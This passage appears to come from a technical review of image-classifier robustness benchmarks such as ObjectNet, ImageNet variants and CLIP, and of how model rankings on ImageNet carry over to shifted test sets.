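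| Viewpoint | 15 points |

They concluded that pose, room and viewpoint explain much of the drop in accuracy, because accuracy mostly returns to its usual level if one keeps only the conditions in which models perform better.

The method probably overstates these differences. A class has about 164 photographs in this subset, or 41 per room, and an accuracy measured on 41 photographs is noisy. Even if the room had no effect, the luckiest of four rooms would beat the unluckiest. For a network that is right 29% of the time, the expected difference is roughly

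$$2.06\sqrt{\frac{0.29 \times 0.71}{41}} \approx 0.15$$

where 2.06 is the average distance, in standard deviations, between the highest and lowest of four random draws. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because accuracy varies so much between classes: it is 60–80% for plungers and safety pins and under 5% for plates and pitchers. The same calculation for three viewpoints gives about 10 points. Chance could thus account for much of the spread by room and a good part of the spread by viewpoint. Choosing the best-performing conditions afterwards has the same problem, since it also picks out the lucky ones.

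*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), which uses images other than ObjectNet's, found that unusual poses mislead deep networks but not people with unlimited time to look.

Barbu and colleagues also list limits to these controls. Workers could match the requested rotation only to within about 20 degrees, and some objects are easier to turn than others, so the real rotations are less evenly distributed than the assigned ones. Workers chose the spot in the room and received no instructions on how tidy it should be. Some classes still tend to have certain colours or to appear in someone's hand.

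ObjectNet is also limited to indoor objects that a person can safely pick up and move, and the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet are about a ninth of ImageNet's 1,000. It has no animals, so it leaves out ImageNet's many dog breeds. If two networks tie on ImageNet because one is better at dogs and the other at kitchenware, the second would score higher on ObjectNet even if the two were equally robust.

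The breakdown by setting covers only one network, so it can't show whether the settings would change how several networks rank. The ranking would change only if an unusual pose, for example, lowered accuracy more for some networks than for others.

### Training on a few ObjectNet photographs

The drop might also have a mundane cause, such as phone cameras or dim rooms, that a network could adapt to after a few examples. Barbu and colleagues tested this by retraining only the last layer of ResNet-152 on ObjectNet photographs, making a single exception to their own ban on training with the dataset.

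| Training photographs per class | Accuracy on shared classes | Accuracy on all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | – |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

Training on eight ObjectNet photographs per class raised the network's accuracy on the shared classes by 10 points, and even with 64 per class it was wrong half the time. In Kornblith and colleagues' work on 11 other datasets, eight photographs per class raised accuracy by about 37 points. Barbu and colleagues take the smaller gain on ObjectNet as a sign that the difficulty lies in its controls on pose, room and viewpoint.

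The comparison is uneven because in the other datasets the network was learning a new task almost from scratch and had more room to improve. Here, ResNet-152 had already been trained on more than a thousand ImageNet photographs of each shared class. Most of the 313 classes were new to the network, so the column for all of them is closer to the usual situation, and its accuracies are low.

Retraining the last layer changes only how the network combines the features it already computes, so the result suggests that features learned from ImageNet describe these photographs poorly. It does not show which property of the photographs causes this.

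### Borji's objection: one object or a whole scene

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, argued that part of the drop came from how Barbu and colleagues ran the test. Object recognition means naming the object in a picture, while object detection means finding and naming each of several objects. ImageNet photographs often show one object close up, and the six networks had learned to name it. A network that answers "toaster" for a photograph labelled "banana" scores zero even if the picture shows both, as also happens with ImageNet's single labels.

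Barbu and colleagues describe the objects in ObjectNet's photographs as centred and rarely hidden, and many of the backgrounds as not particularly cluttered. Borji, by contrast, thought the scenes were more cluttered than ImageNet's, but had not counted the objects in them.

Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs of the shared classes and ran six networks on the boxed area alone. Three of them, AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, were also in the original study. Because Barbu and colleagues' code was not available, Borji also ran the networks on the whole photographs. The boxes raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points over those runs and by 10 to 15 points over the published results. Borji's whole-photograph scores were lower than the published ones, and he suggests that the original team may have improved its scores with test-time augmentation, which means running a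 network on several altered copies of each image.

The gain over Borji's own runs is the better measure of the boxes' effect, because only the input changed. For example, accuracy on bananas was 27% with whole photographs and 70% with boxes.

Borji adds the largest gain from cropping, 30 points, to the best published results and still finds accuracy on ObjectNet at least 15 points lower than on ImageNet. This comparison uses cropped ObjectNet photographs but whole ImageNet ones. Cropping the ImageNet photographs might raise their scores too, which would widen the gap.

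The boxes could help both by making ObjectNet look more like ImageNet and by making the task easier for any classifier. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021), the fuller version of the reanalysis, reports an experiment on the second effect. Borji took 1,000 photographs of ten classes from MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. He fine-tuned one small network on whole photographs, another on boxes and a third on objects cut out along their outlines, then tested each on the kind of image it had trained on. The accuracies were 66.9%, 78% and 80.3%, respectively. Boxes helped even when the training and test images were of the same kind, so part of the gain on ObjectNet probably comes from an easier task. The test had only 300 photographs, too few to tell the results for boxes and cut-out objects apart.

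Barbu and colleagues' top-5 scores are a partial answer to Borji's objection. A network with five guesses can name both a toaster and a banana in the same photograph, yet the drop in accuracy was just as large. Borji replies that all five guesses may name other things in the scene. He would prefer to accept any correct label, as Shankar and colleagues did for ImageNet, but nobody had labelled every object in the ObjectNet photographs.

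Clutter affects the ranking of models only if some networks handle it better than others. All six of Borji's networks gained from the boxes, but the gains varied between 20 and 30 points, which could reorder networks that are close together. A model's rank on ObjectNet may therefore depend partly on how well it handles several objects at once, which has little to do with rotation or viewpoint.

In a further small test, Borji applied 14 distortions, such as blur, snow and heavy compression, to 1,130 ObjectNet photographs. ResNet-152 did best at every level of distortion, followed by Inception-v3 and then VGG-19, the same order as on ImageNet.

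While drawing the boxes, Borji also noticed some wrong labels and some objects that he could identify only by reading the packaging. Several groups of classes are easy to confuse, such as T-shirt, dress, sweater, suit jacket and skirt. Borji shows examples of these problems but does not count them, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy drop they explain.

### How hard the photographs are for people

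Barbu and colleagues estimate human accuracy at about 95%, a preliminary figure based on seven people who said which objects were present in a scene. The photographs they consistently got wrong showed unusual examples of a class, or objects seen from an angle that hides their shape. Borji points out that naming the objects in a scene differs from classifying a single object, so the 95% is not directly comparable to the networks' scores.

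Part of the same group later ran a much larger test, reported in *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023). They measured an image's difficulty by how long people need to see it to recognise it. They took 2,500 photographs each from ImageNet and ObjectNet, spread over 50 shared classes, and cropped them around the object. Each photograph appeared for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, followed by a pattern that interrupts visual processing. The viewer then chose one of 50 class names, with no time limit. After removing faulty images, the researchers had 200,382 answers about 4,771 photographs.

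The minimum viewing time of an image is the shortest exposure at which at least half the viewers name its object correctly. ImageNet and ObjectNet were about equally hard as measured by the number of wrong answers, and slightly under 90% of the photographs in each were easy. ObjectNet's random poses and rooms barely changed the mix of easy and hard images for human viewers.

This seems to conflict with Borji's remark that many ObjectNet images are hard even for people, but the design of the experiment explains some of the difference. Mayo and colleagues picked 50 classes that are unlike one another, which removes most confusions between similar objects such as sweaters and T-shirts, and the cropping removes clutter. In a laboratory version with 12 people and 200 photographs, viewers given ten seconds to look were almost always right. The large drop in the networks' accuracy is therefore unlikely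 to be because the objects are unrecognisable.

Networks and people still struggle with some of the same photographs. Images that people need to view for longer to recognize are also ones that networks learn later in training and misclassify after smaller alterations.

Mayo and colleagues then compared the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet on easy and hard photographs. For people the gap was about zero on both, but for networks it was wider on the hard ones. In most model families, larger versions narrowed the gap on easy photographs but did little to narrow it on hard ones. The main exception was CLIP, a family trained on images paired with text.

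Most ObjectNet photographs are easy, so the average score can hide this difference. A larger network can overtake a smaller one on average without doing any better on the photographs where people still have a clear advantage. The ranking on the hard photographs alone would be more useful to someone who expects difficult images, for example from a camera in a badly lit room.

The original study included a guess that people's accuracy might fall towards that of networks if they had little enough time to look. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* tested this and found that human accuracy fell to the networks' level when each image appeared for only 40 milliseconds. People seem to use extra time to work out an odd pose, whereas a standard network makes a single pass through its layers however difficult the picture.

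### Separating models that tie on ImageNet

Recent models score so closely on ImageNet that small differences decide their order, but their ObjectNet scores often differ more. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces a network trained on unlabeled images, compares nine networks using the same procedure. The team froze each network, trained a single final layer on ImageNet's training photographs, and tested the result on several datasets without further training.

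The nine models score between 84.8% and 89.3% on ImageNet, a range of 4.5 points, and between 54.5% and 80.2% on ObjectNet, a range of almost 26 points. DINOv3 and AM-RADIO differ by 0.4 points on ImageNet and by 10.6 points on ObjectNet.

Nine networks make 36 pairs. Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, one pair changes order and three are tied on one set or the other, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.86. Between ImageNet and ObjectNet, six pairs change order and one is tied:

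$$\tau = \frac{29 - 6}{36} \approx 0.64$$

The top three networks on ImageNet are also the top three on ObjectNet, and the last is last on both. Six pairs of networks change order between the two. Three of these pairs are less than a point apart on ImageNet, so their changes of order mean little. The other three all involve Web-DINO, which is eighth on ImageNet and fifth on ObjectNet. It is 2.1 points behind AM-RADIO on ImageNet and 1.3 points ahead of it on ObjectNet, and both gaps are larger than sampling noise would explain. A network that leads another by two points on ImageNet usually leads it on ObjectNet too, but not always.

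In 2019 Barbu and colleagues expected that more data would bring diminishing returns and that progress on ObjectNet might need new architectures. The largest model in *Perception Encoder* (2025) was trained on 5.4 billion images paired with text and on captioned videos. Without training on labelled examples from either benchmark, it scored 85.4% on ImageNet and 88.2% on the 113 ObjectNet classes shared with ImageNet. The gap between the two benchmarks has therefore closed for the best models on the shared classes, although accuracy across all 313 ObjectNet classes is 79.0%.

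## Hundreds of models tested on many ImageNet variants

In 2019, the ImageNetV2 study tested 67 classifiers and the ObjectNet study tested six. Nearly all of them had been trained on ImageNet in the standard way. A ranking that holds among such similar networks might not hold once the list includes networks built to withstand noise, blur or deliberate attack. In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 trained ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, which took about a billion predictions.

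### How well one line fits 204 models

The collection includes 78 standard networks, from AlexNet to EfficientNet, trained on ImageNet's training photographs without any method meant to improve robustness. Another 86 use a robustness method, such as training on distorted photographs, and 30 were trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. These published counts add up to 194, ten fewer than the total of 204.

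Most of the test conditions are synthetic. Taori and colleagues altered ImageNet's validation photographs in 20 ways. They prepared 18 of these alterations in two versions, because saving an altered picture as a JPEG changes it again and can affect accuracy.

The natural shifts came from ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and two sets of video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. The video sets have only 30 and 24 broad classes respectively, such as groups of related animals. When a test set covers only some of ImageNet's classes, accuracy on it is compared with ImageNet accuracy on those same classes.

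They fitted a line to the standard networks on each of these sets. The line's r² is the share of the variation in the new accuracies that it explains, so an r² of 1 would mean every network falls exactly on the line.

| Test set | Images | r² of the line | Approximate Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.95 or more |
| ObjectNet (shared classes) | 18,574 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
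| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 1,109 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| YTBB-Robust | 2,530 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

The last column is a conversion. If the two sets of accuracies follow a joint normal distribution, the correlation *r* between them fixes Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$$

Real sets of models follow that distribution only loosely, but the conversion gives a reasonable result for ImageNetV2, where tau is 0.96 across all 67 models.

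Taori and colleagues offer two explanations for the looser fit on YTBB-Robust. Its categories match ImageNet's classes poorly, and the video sets are so small that chance can move a network's score by one or two percentage points.

A high r² has the same weakness as a high tau, because it depends on how different the models are. Suppose the points on ObjectNet scatter around the line just as they do now, but the models span only a quarter of the range of accuracies. The variation that the line explains shrinks to a sixteenth and the scatter stays the same:

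$$r^2 = \frac{0.95/16}{0.95/16 + 0.05} \approx 0.54$$

Tau would then fall from 0.86 to about 0.53, so almost one in four pairs of models would change order. The nine recent networks in the DINOv3 comparison have a tau of 0.64 on ObjectNet, which is between these two figures.

### Effective robustness and changes of order

In symbols, the effective robustness of a model *f*, its distance above or below the line, is

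$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

where β(*x*) is the accuracy on the new images that the line gives for an ImageNet accuracy of *x*. Taori and colleagues fit the line on the logit scale, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretches the two ends much as the probit scale does. They leave the robust networks and those with extra data out of the fit, so that β describes what ordinary progress on ImageNet brings.

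Recht and colleagues' straight line for ImageNetV2 is easier to use by hand. For a network with 80% accuracy on ImageNet, it predicts 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% on ImageNetV2. If the network scores 72%, its effective robustness is +3.4 points. A second network with 82% on ImageNet that sits exactly on the line scores 70.8% on ImageNetV2, so the first network ranks above it there despite scoring two points lower on ImageNet.

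In general, let network A have the lower ImageNet accuracy and B the higher, and let *m* be the slope of the line between them. A overtakes B on the new images when

$$\rho_A - \rho_B > m\,(x_B - x_A)$$

where *x* is ImageNet accuracy. The left side is A's advantage in effective robustness, and the right side is the lead that the line predicts for B. A steep line therefore protects the order, because it turns a small lead on ImageNet into a large one that A has to make up.

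The highest effective robustness on ImageNetV2 of any network in the testbed is +2.1 points, for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000. Nearly all the standard networks lie within a point of the line that predicts ImageNetV2 accuracy from ImageNet accuracy, so two of them differ by at most about two points in effective robustness. Because the line's slope is a little above 1, a standard network that leads another by two points on ImageNet almost always leads it on ImageNetV2 too.

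The ranking changes more among networks trained on extra data. A ResNeXt pretrained on Instagram photographs scores 84.2% on ImageNet and has an effective robustness of +1.5 points on ImageNetV2. A wide ResNet-101 pretrained on the full ImageNet database scores 84.8%, with an effective robustness of −1.35 points. The line predicts that the wide ResNet will lead by less than one point on ImageNetV2, but the 2.9-point gap in effective robustness puts the ResNeXt about two points ahead.

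A method can move a network far above the line while reducing its accuracy on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the network's accuracy on the new images with the method minus its accuracy on them without it.

The two measures give conflicting results on a stricter version of the video test, which counts a prediction as correct only if the network is right on a frame and on up to 20 similar frames around it. Adversarially trained networks, which are trained on images altered to fool them, average 6.7 points above the line on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, but the ResNet-50 versions score 8.5 points lower on average than an ordinary ResNet-50.

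### Corrupted photographs: ImageNet-C

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation photographs, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital damage such as pixelation.

Ordinary networks keep most of their order under such changes. Taori and colleagues list each model's score averaged over all their corruptions, and the list includes seven of the eight models in Recht and colleagues' summary table.

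| Network | ImageNet | Average under corruption |
|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.7% | 61.8% |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 47.8% |
| Inception-v3 | 77.3% | 49.8% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 49.4% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 37.9% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 21.6% |

ResNet-152 falls behind Inception-v3 and DenseNet-161, while the other 19 of the 21 pairs of networks keep their order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.81. The same seven networks have a tau of 0.90 on ImageNetV2. The gaps between networks change more than their order. PNASNet leads ResNet-152 by 4 points on ImageNet and by 14 under corruption.

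Networks trained on distorted images do not follow this order. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods of distorting training photographs, scores 75.8% on ImageNet, slightly below an ordinary ResNet-50 and well below SENet-154, which scores 81.3%. On corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, it scores highest of the three, with 58.3% against 41.6% for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 54.1% for SENet-154.

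Taori and colleagues trained several ResNet-50s on single corruptions and on one combination of four, and the robustness gains mostly did not carry over to other corruptions. A model ranking on a particular corruption may therefore reflect which models were trained on it.

### Photographs that fooled a ResNet-50: ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs, selected for difficulty, in 200 of ImageNet's classes. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded labelled images from Flickr, iNaturalist (a site for sightings of plants and animals) and other sources, and kept only those that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

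This selection changes the slope of the trend at ResNet-50's accuracy. Networks with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, the rate expected from guessing among 200 classes. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore had to fit two lines that meet at ResNet-50.

Below the bend, the ranking on ImageNet-A means almost nothing because all the scores are near zero. Above it, the line is steep, so networks that are almost tied on ImageNet score further apart on ImageNet-A. But the position of the bend depends on which network was used to filter the images. That network, a ResNet-50, scores zero by construction, so it ranks last, even behind networks it beats on ImageNet.

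Fast progress on such a set may show only that newer networks make different mistakes from the old one. Taori and colleagues point to a similar case in language processing. When SWAG, a test of common-sense inference filtered in the same way, came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, the language model BERT scored 86%.

### Drawings, sculptures and sketches: ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch

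ImageNet-R has 30,000 images of renditions, such as paintings and sculptures, in 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50,000 black-and-white sketches covering all 1,000 classes. A network that recognises dogs mainly by their fur has much less information to use in both datasets.

The standard networks still follow a rising line on these sets, but some other networks lie far above it. The one furthest above the line, with 29.1 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, was trained on far more data than ImageNet contains, and that data may have included drawings. Among networks trained without extra data, the ResNeXt-101 with DeepAugment and AugMix has 11.2 points.

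Adversarial training helps more here than on ImageNetV2. One network that combines it with layers that reduce noise in its internal signals has an effective robustness of +22.7 and beats the same network without these changes by 5.7 points. The changes lower its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the unmodified network ranks higher there.

The network with the highest effective robustness does not have the highest accuracy, however. Among networks trained without extra data, an EfficientNet trained with AdvProp, a gentler form of adversarial training, scores highest on ImageNet-R, at 57.8%. Its effective robustness is only +7.5, but its ImageNet accuracy is much higher than the noise-cleaning network's. For classifying drawings, ImageNet accuracy and the training method both matter, but the ranking on ImageNet-R itself is a better guide than either.

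### Robustness to altered images and to new photographs

If resistance to noise and attacks also helped on new photographs, researchers could test it easily and improve a network's rank on natural shifts. The attacks changed each image by amounts too small for a person to notice, chosen to make that particular network fail. Taori and colleagues checked whether the resistance carried over by correlating robustness to these synthetic changes with effective robustness on each natural test set, leaving out the standard networks.

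| Natural test set | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.35 | 0.30 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that one kind of robustness predicts the other perfectly, and 0 would mean that it does not help at all. Resistance to corruptions and attacks barely predicts robustness on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Four networks illustrate the figures for ImageNetV2.

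| Network | ImageNet | Under corruption | Under attack | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENet-154 | 81.3% | 54.1% | 31% | −0.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 41.6% | 21% | −0.8 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | 34% | −0.1 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 62.4% | 32.4% | 60% | +0.5 |

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 correctly classifies almost three times as many attacked images as the ordinary one, and its ImageNetV2 accuracy is half a point above the line. It still ranks far below the others on ImageNetV2 because its ImageNet accuracy is so low.

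The correlation on ImageNetV2 is low partly because of noise. Almost all the networks lie within two points of the line, and the margin of error for a score on 10,000 images is about 0.9 points, which leaves little variation that anything could predict. Noise is a weaker explanation for ImageNet-R, where effective robustness varies by tens of points. There the correlation with robustness to corruptions rises to 0.76 when only the networks with robustness methods other than adversarial training are counted.

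Robustness to some single corruptions is a better predictor than the average over all of them. Networks that cope well with changed brightness tend to lie above the line on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.56 for one version of the test. But a ResNet-50 trained on brightened images has an effective robustness of −0.3, close to the −0.4 of the ordinary network from the same series. Resistance to brightness changes therefore seems to accompany better performance on new photographs without causing it.

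The robustness methods available in 2020 substantially changed model rankings on corrupted images and drawings, but barely changed them on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, because a network's rank there still followed from its ImageNet accuracy.

### Tuning and training time move models along the line

Two laboratories can train the same architecture and get different accuracies because one tuned it more carefully. If tuning helped on ImageNet and not elsewhere, an ImageNet ranking would partly reflect tuning that doesn't help on other images. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line*, as part of a much larger study with more than 3,000 trained models and 100,000 evaluations. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour methods, which label an image by its most similar training examples, to modern deep networks.

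Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, because its small images make it practical to train thousands of networks. The table gives the r² of the linear fit on the probit scale for each pair of datasets.

| Training source | New test images | Models | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a repeat collection | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a second repeat | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
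| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, pictures from ImageNet | 456 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with changed brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Computer-drawn objects | Same objects, new lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst-scoring region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, pre-trained networks | 66 | 0.881 |
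| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

The linear fits are about as tight for CINIC-10 and STL-10 as for the repeat collections, although their pictures come from a different source. Model rankings can therefore hold on more than careful copies of a test set. The paper also reports shifts with no such line, including tissue slides from a new hospital, and proposes a simple statistical model of when lines appear.

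To test the effect of tuning, Miller and colleagues varied one thing at a time on CIFAR-10 and plotted the results against the line for CIFAR-10.2. They changed the size of the networks and the settings that control learning, scored each network after every pass through the training data, and trained networks on random subsets of between 1% and 80% of the images. In all three cases the points stayed on the same line, with an r² of 0.99. Four other shifts, including fog and satellite images, gave the same result.

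A better-tuned model therefore gains on both test sets, by the amounts that the line predicts. An architecture that scores poorly because it was trained too briefly will score poorly on both. This supports using ImageNet scores to choose settings as well as architectures, at least for shifts where the models' accuracies on the two test sets lie close to a line.

Taori and colleagues had found the same when they varied the amount of ImageNet training data. They trained some networks on between 1/32 and 1/2 of the training photographs, and others on 500, 250 or 125 of the classes. Accuracy fell with less data, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change.

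The evidence for ImageNet is narrower than one might expect from the total of 3,000 models. Only one row in the table covers networks trained on ImageNet, and its test set is the closest copy of the original. For corrupted images, though, Miller and colleagues report that the trends are closer to linear on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, so results on small images may understate how regular the trends are on larger ones.

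### What a second test set adds

Robustness test sets are worth running if they show differences between models that ImageNet accuracy does not. To see how much they add, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) scored 39 networks from 12 families on 23 robustness measures in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They found that all the measures ranked the networks in much the same way.

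They then built a simple classifier to guess a network's family from its scores. It had some success with ImageNet accuracy alone, and adding a robustness score usually helped only a little. The most helpful scores came from new photographs or video, especially ObjectNet and the YouTube frames, while altered versions of ImageNet's own pictures added less.

This agrees with Taori and colleagues' result from a much larger collection. Both results support testing on ObjectNet before another blurred copy of ImageNet. With 39 networks, however, Djolonga and colleagues could easily have missed a test set that separates two particular families, and the ability to guess a network's family is only an indirect measure of a test's usefulness.

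Their study also gives a reason to distrust small differences between models on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Networks are usually tested at a single image size, the one their makers recommend. The team tested every network at eight sizes, from 64 to 768 pixels across. Choosing the best size made little difference on ImageNet, but in most cases it raised accuracy significantly on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Rankings on these two sets therefore partly reflect the recommended image sizes. In practice nobody could choose the best size this way, because doing so requires labelled images from the new source.

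Even on a single dataset, the ranking of models can depend on the mix of images. Djolonga and colleagues made SI-Score, a synthetic test set, by pasting 614 cut-out objects onto 867 backgrounds at different sizes, positions and angles. They compared two ResNet-50s that differ in how they rescale their activations. One was better on small objects and the other on large ones, so a test set with more small objects could reverse their order.

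### Three thousand architectures with nearly equal scores

Network designers usually choose among candidates that are much closer together than AlexNet and PNASNet. Neural architecture search automates this choice by trying many layouts and keeping the one with the best score, normally ImageNet accuracy. In *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025) tested whether the winning layout also does well on shifted images.

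They studied vision transformers, networks that cut a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. Training thousands of them separately would take too much computation, so they drew 1,000 architectures at random from each of three existing "supernets", large networks that contain many smaller architectures and need training only once. Each architecture kept the weights from its part of the supernet. Earlier work had found that such networks perform about as well as ones trained separately.

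Every architecture was then tested on eight shifted datasets. Besides ImageNet-A, -C, -R and -Sketch, these include ImageNet-P, whose photographs change slightly from frame to frame, and ImageNet-D, which contains generated images selected because they were hard to classify. ImageNet-O instead tests whether a model can detect that an image belongs to no known class.

Ho and colleagues computed Kendall's tau between ImageNet accuracy and the result on each shifted dataset. Tau was highest for ImageNet-P, the mildest shift, and relatively low for the other seven. They conclude that ImageNet accuracy "might not be a very good indicator" of accuracy on shifted images.

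The ranges of scores help explain why. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the best and worst of the 1,000 architectures from each supernet.

| Supernet | ImageNet | Average over shifted tests | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 1.06 | 3.81 | 9.79 |
| Small | 2.25 | 4.86 | 9.65 |
| Base | 0.56 | 2.74 | 7.99 |

The ImageNet scores of the 1,000 Base architectures all lie within 0.56 points of one another, less than the width of a single score's 95% confidence interval (about 0.7 points). Most of the 499,500 pairs are therefore effectively ties, and no second test set could reproduce their order reliably.

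The r² calculation for a narrow group of models applies here, so the low tau values do not contradict the tight lines in Taori and colleagues' study. A ten-point lead on ImageNet is good evidence of a lead on most of these test sets, but a half-point lead is almost no evidence.

The differences on the shifted sets are still too large to be noise alone. ImageNet-D has about 4,800 images, which gives a margin of error of roughly one point at these networks' low scores, and the architectures differ by 8 to 10 points. A designer who looks only at ImageNet would miss these differences. Ho and colleagues also found that the range widens as corruptions become more severe.

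To imitate a real search, they split the Small architectures into 30 bands by number of parameters (adjustable weights) and took the one with the highest ImageNet accuracy in each band. These architectures were generally not the most accurate in their bands on the shifted datasets.

The property most closely linked to accuracy on the shifted sets was the embedding dimension, the length of the list of numbers the network uses to describe each patch. Small architectures with an embedding dimension of 320 mostly clustered at low accuracy on these sets, and those with 384 or 448 clustered higher. Depth had a slight effect, and the number of attention heads, which compare patches in parallel, had almost none.

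In a separate check, the team trained a standard vision transformer from scratch on 100 ImageNet classes and changed one property at a time. Raising the embedding dimension from 768 to 840 increased accuracy on ImageNet-R from 41.6% to 48.3%, while adding four layers to the original twelve lowered it to 37.8%. The published comparison gives no ImageNet accuracies for these networks, so it is unclear whether the wider network did better on ImageNet-R than its ImageNet accuracy would predict or was more accurate in general. If it was more accurate in general, choosing by ImageNet accuracy would have selected it too.

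## Models trained on web-scale data

Almost all the networks compared so far learned from the same 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, and their accuracies on new images mostly fell along one line when plotted against their ImageNet accuracies. The accurate networks that lay clearly above the line had usually trained on far more data, although Taori and colleagues found that extra data didn't always help. In 2021 OpenAI introduced CLIP, a model that learned from captioned pictures on the internet and could sort photographs into ImageNet's classes without training on ImageNet's labels. It matched the accuracy of an older network on ImageNet and beat it by tens of percentage points on other images.

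### How CLIP learns from captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images, each paired with the text that accompanied it online. CLIP has an image encoder, *g*, that turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, *h*, that turns text into a list of the same length. Contrastive training adjusts both encoders so that a picture's list is similar to the list for its own text and unlike the lists for other texts. OpenAI's summary of the work, *CLIP*, describes the task as picking the right text for an image from 32,768 randomly chosen texts.

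To classify a picture *x*, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and CLIP picks the class whose caption fits best:

$$\text{prediction}(x) = \arg\max_j \; \langle g(x), h(s_j) \rangle$$

where *s*ⱼ is the caption for class *j* and the brackets multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. This is zero-shot classification, because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the task.

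Users can also change CLIP's classes by typing new names, which helps when a test set's classes don't match ImageNet's. For example, one set of YouTube frames has the class "person", which an ImageNet network can only approximate by combining its scores for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. Using the test set's own class names raised CLIP's accuracy on these frames by 26.9 points.

Training on web data doesn't prepare a model for every kind of image. Zero-shot CLIP correctly classifies only 88% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, compared with 99.75% for people. OpenAI found that CLIP's accuracy can also depend on how the user words the captions.

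### A tie on ImageNet and large gaps elsewhere

Radford and colleagues compared their best zero-shot model with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet's labels. The two have the same ImageNet accuracy.

| Test images | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | CLIP's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
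| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

Two of these comparisons give CLIP an advantage. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and a ResNet-101 is a deeper network of the same design, so it probably makes many of the same mistakes. On ObjectNet, CLIP used the class names supplied with that dataset. With ImageNet's names it scores 70.0%, still more than twice the ResNet-101's accuracy.

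CLIP's smallest lead, on ImageNetV2, is still large for that test set. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts 64.4% for a network with 76.2% on ImageNet, so CLIP's effective robustness (its accuracy beyond what the line predicts) is 5.7 points. The highest among the networks Taori and colleagues collected was 2.1. A standard network would need about 81.4% on ImageNet to match CLIP on ImageNetV2. One with 80% would therefore score almost four points above CLIP on ImageNet but below it on ImageNetV2.

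CLIP's advantage depends on the kind of shift. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP is not robust to synthetic shifts or adversarial attacks.

### Separating the possible causes

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the captions used for classification, and contrastive training.

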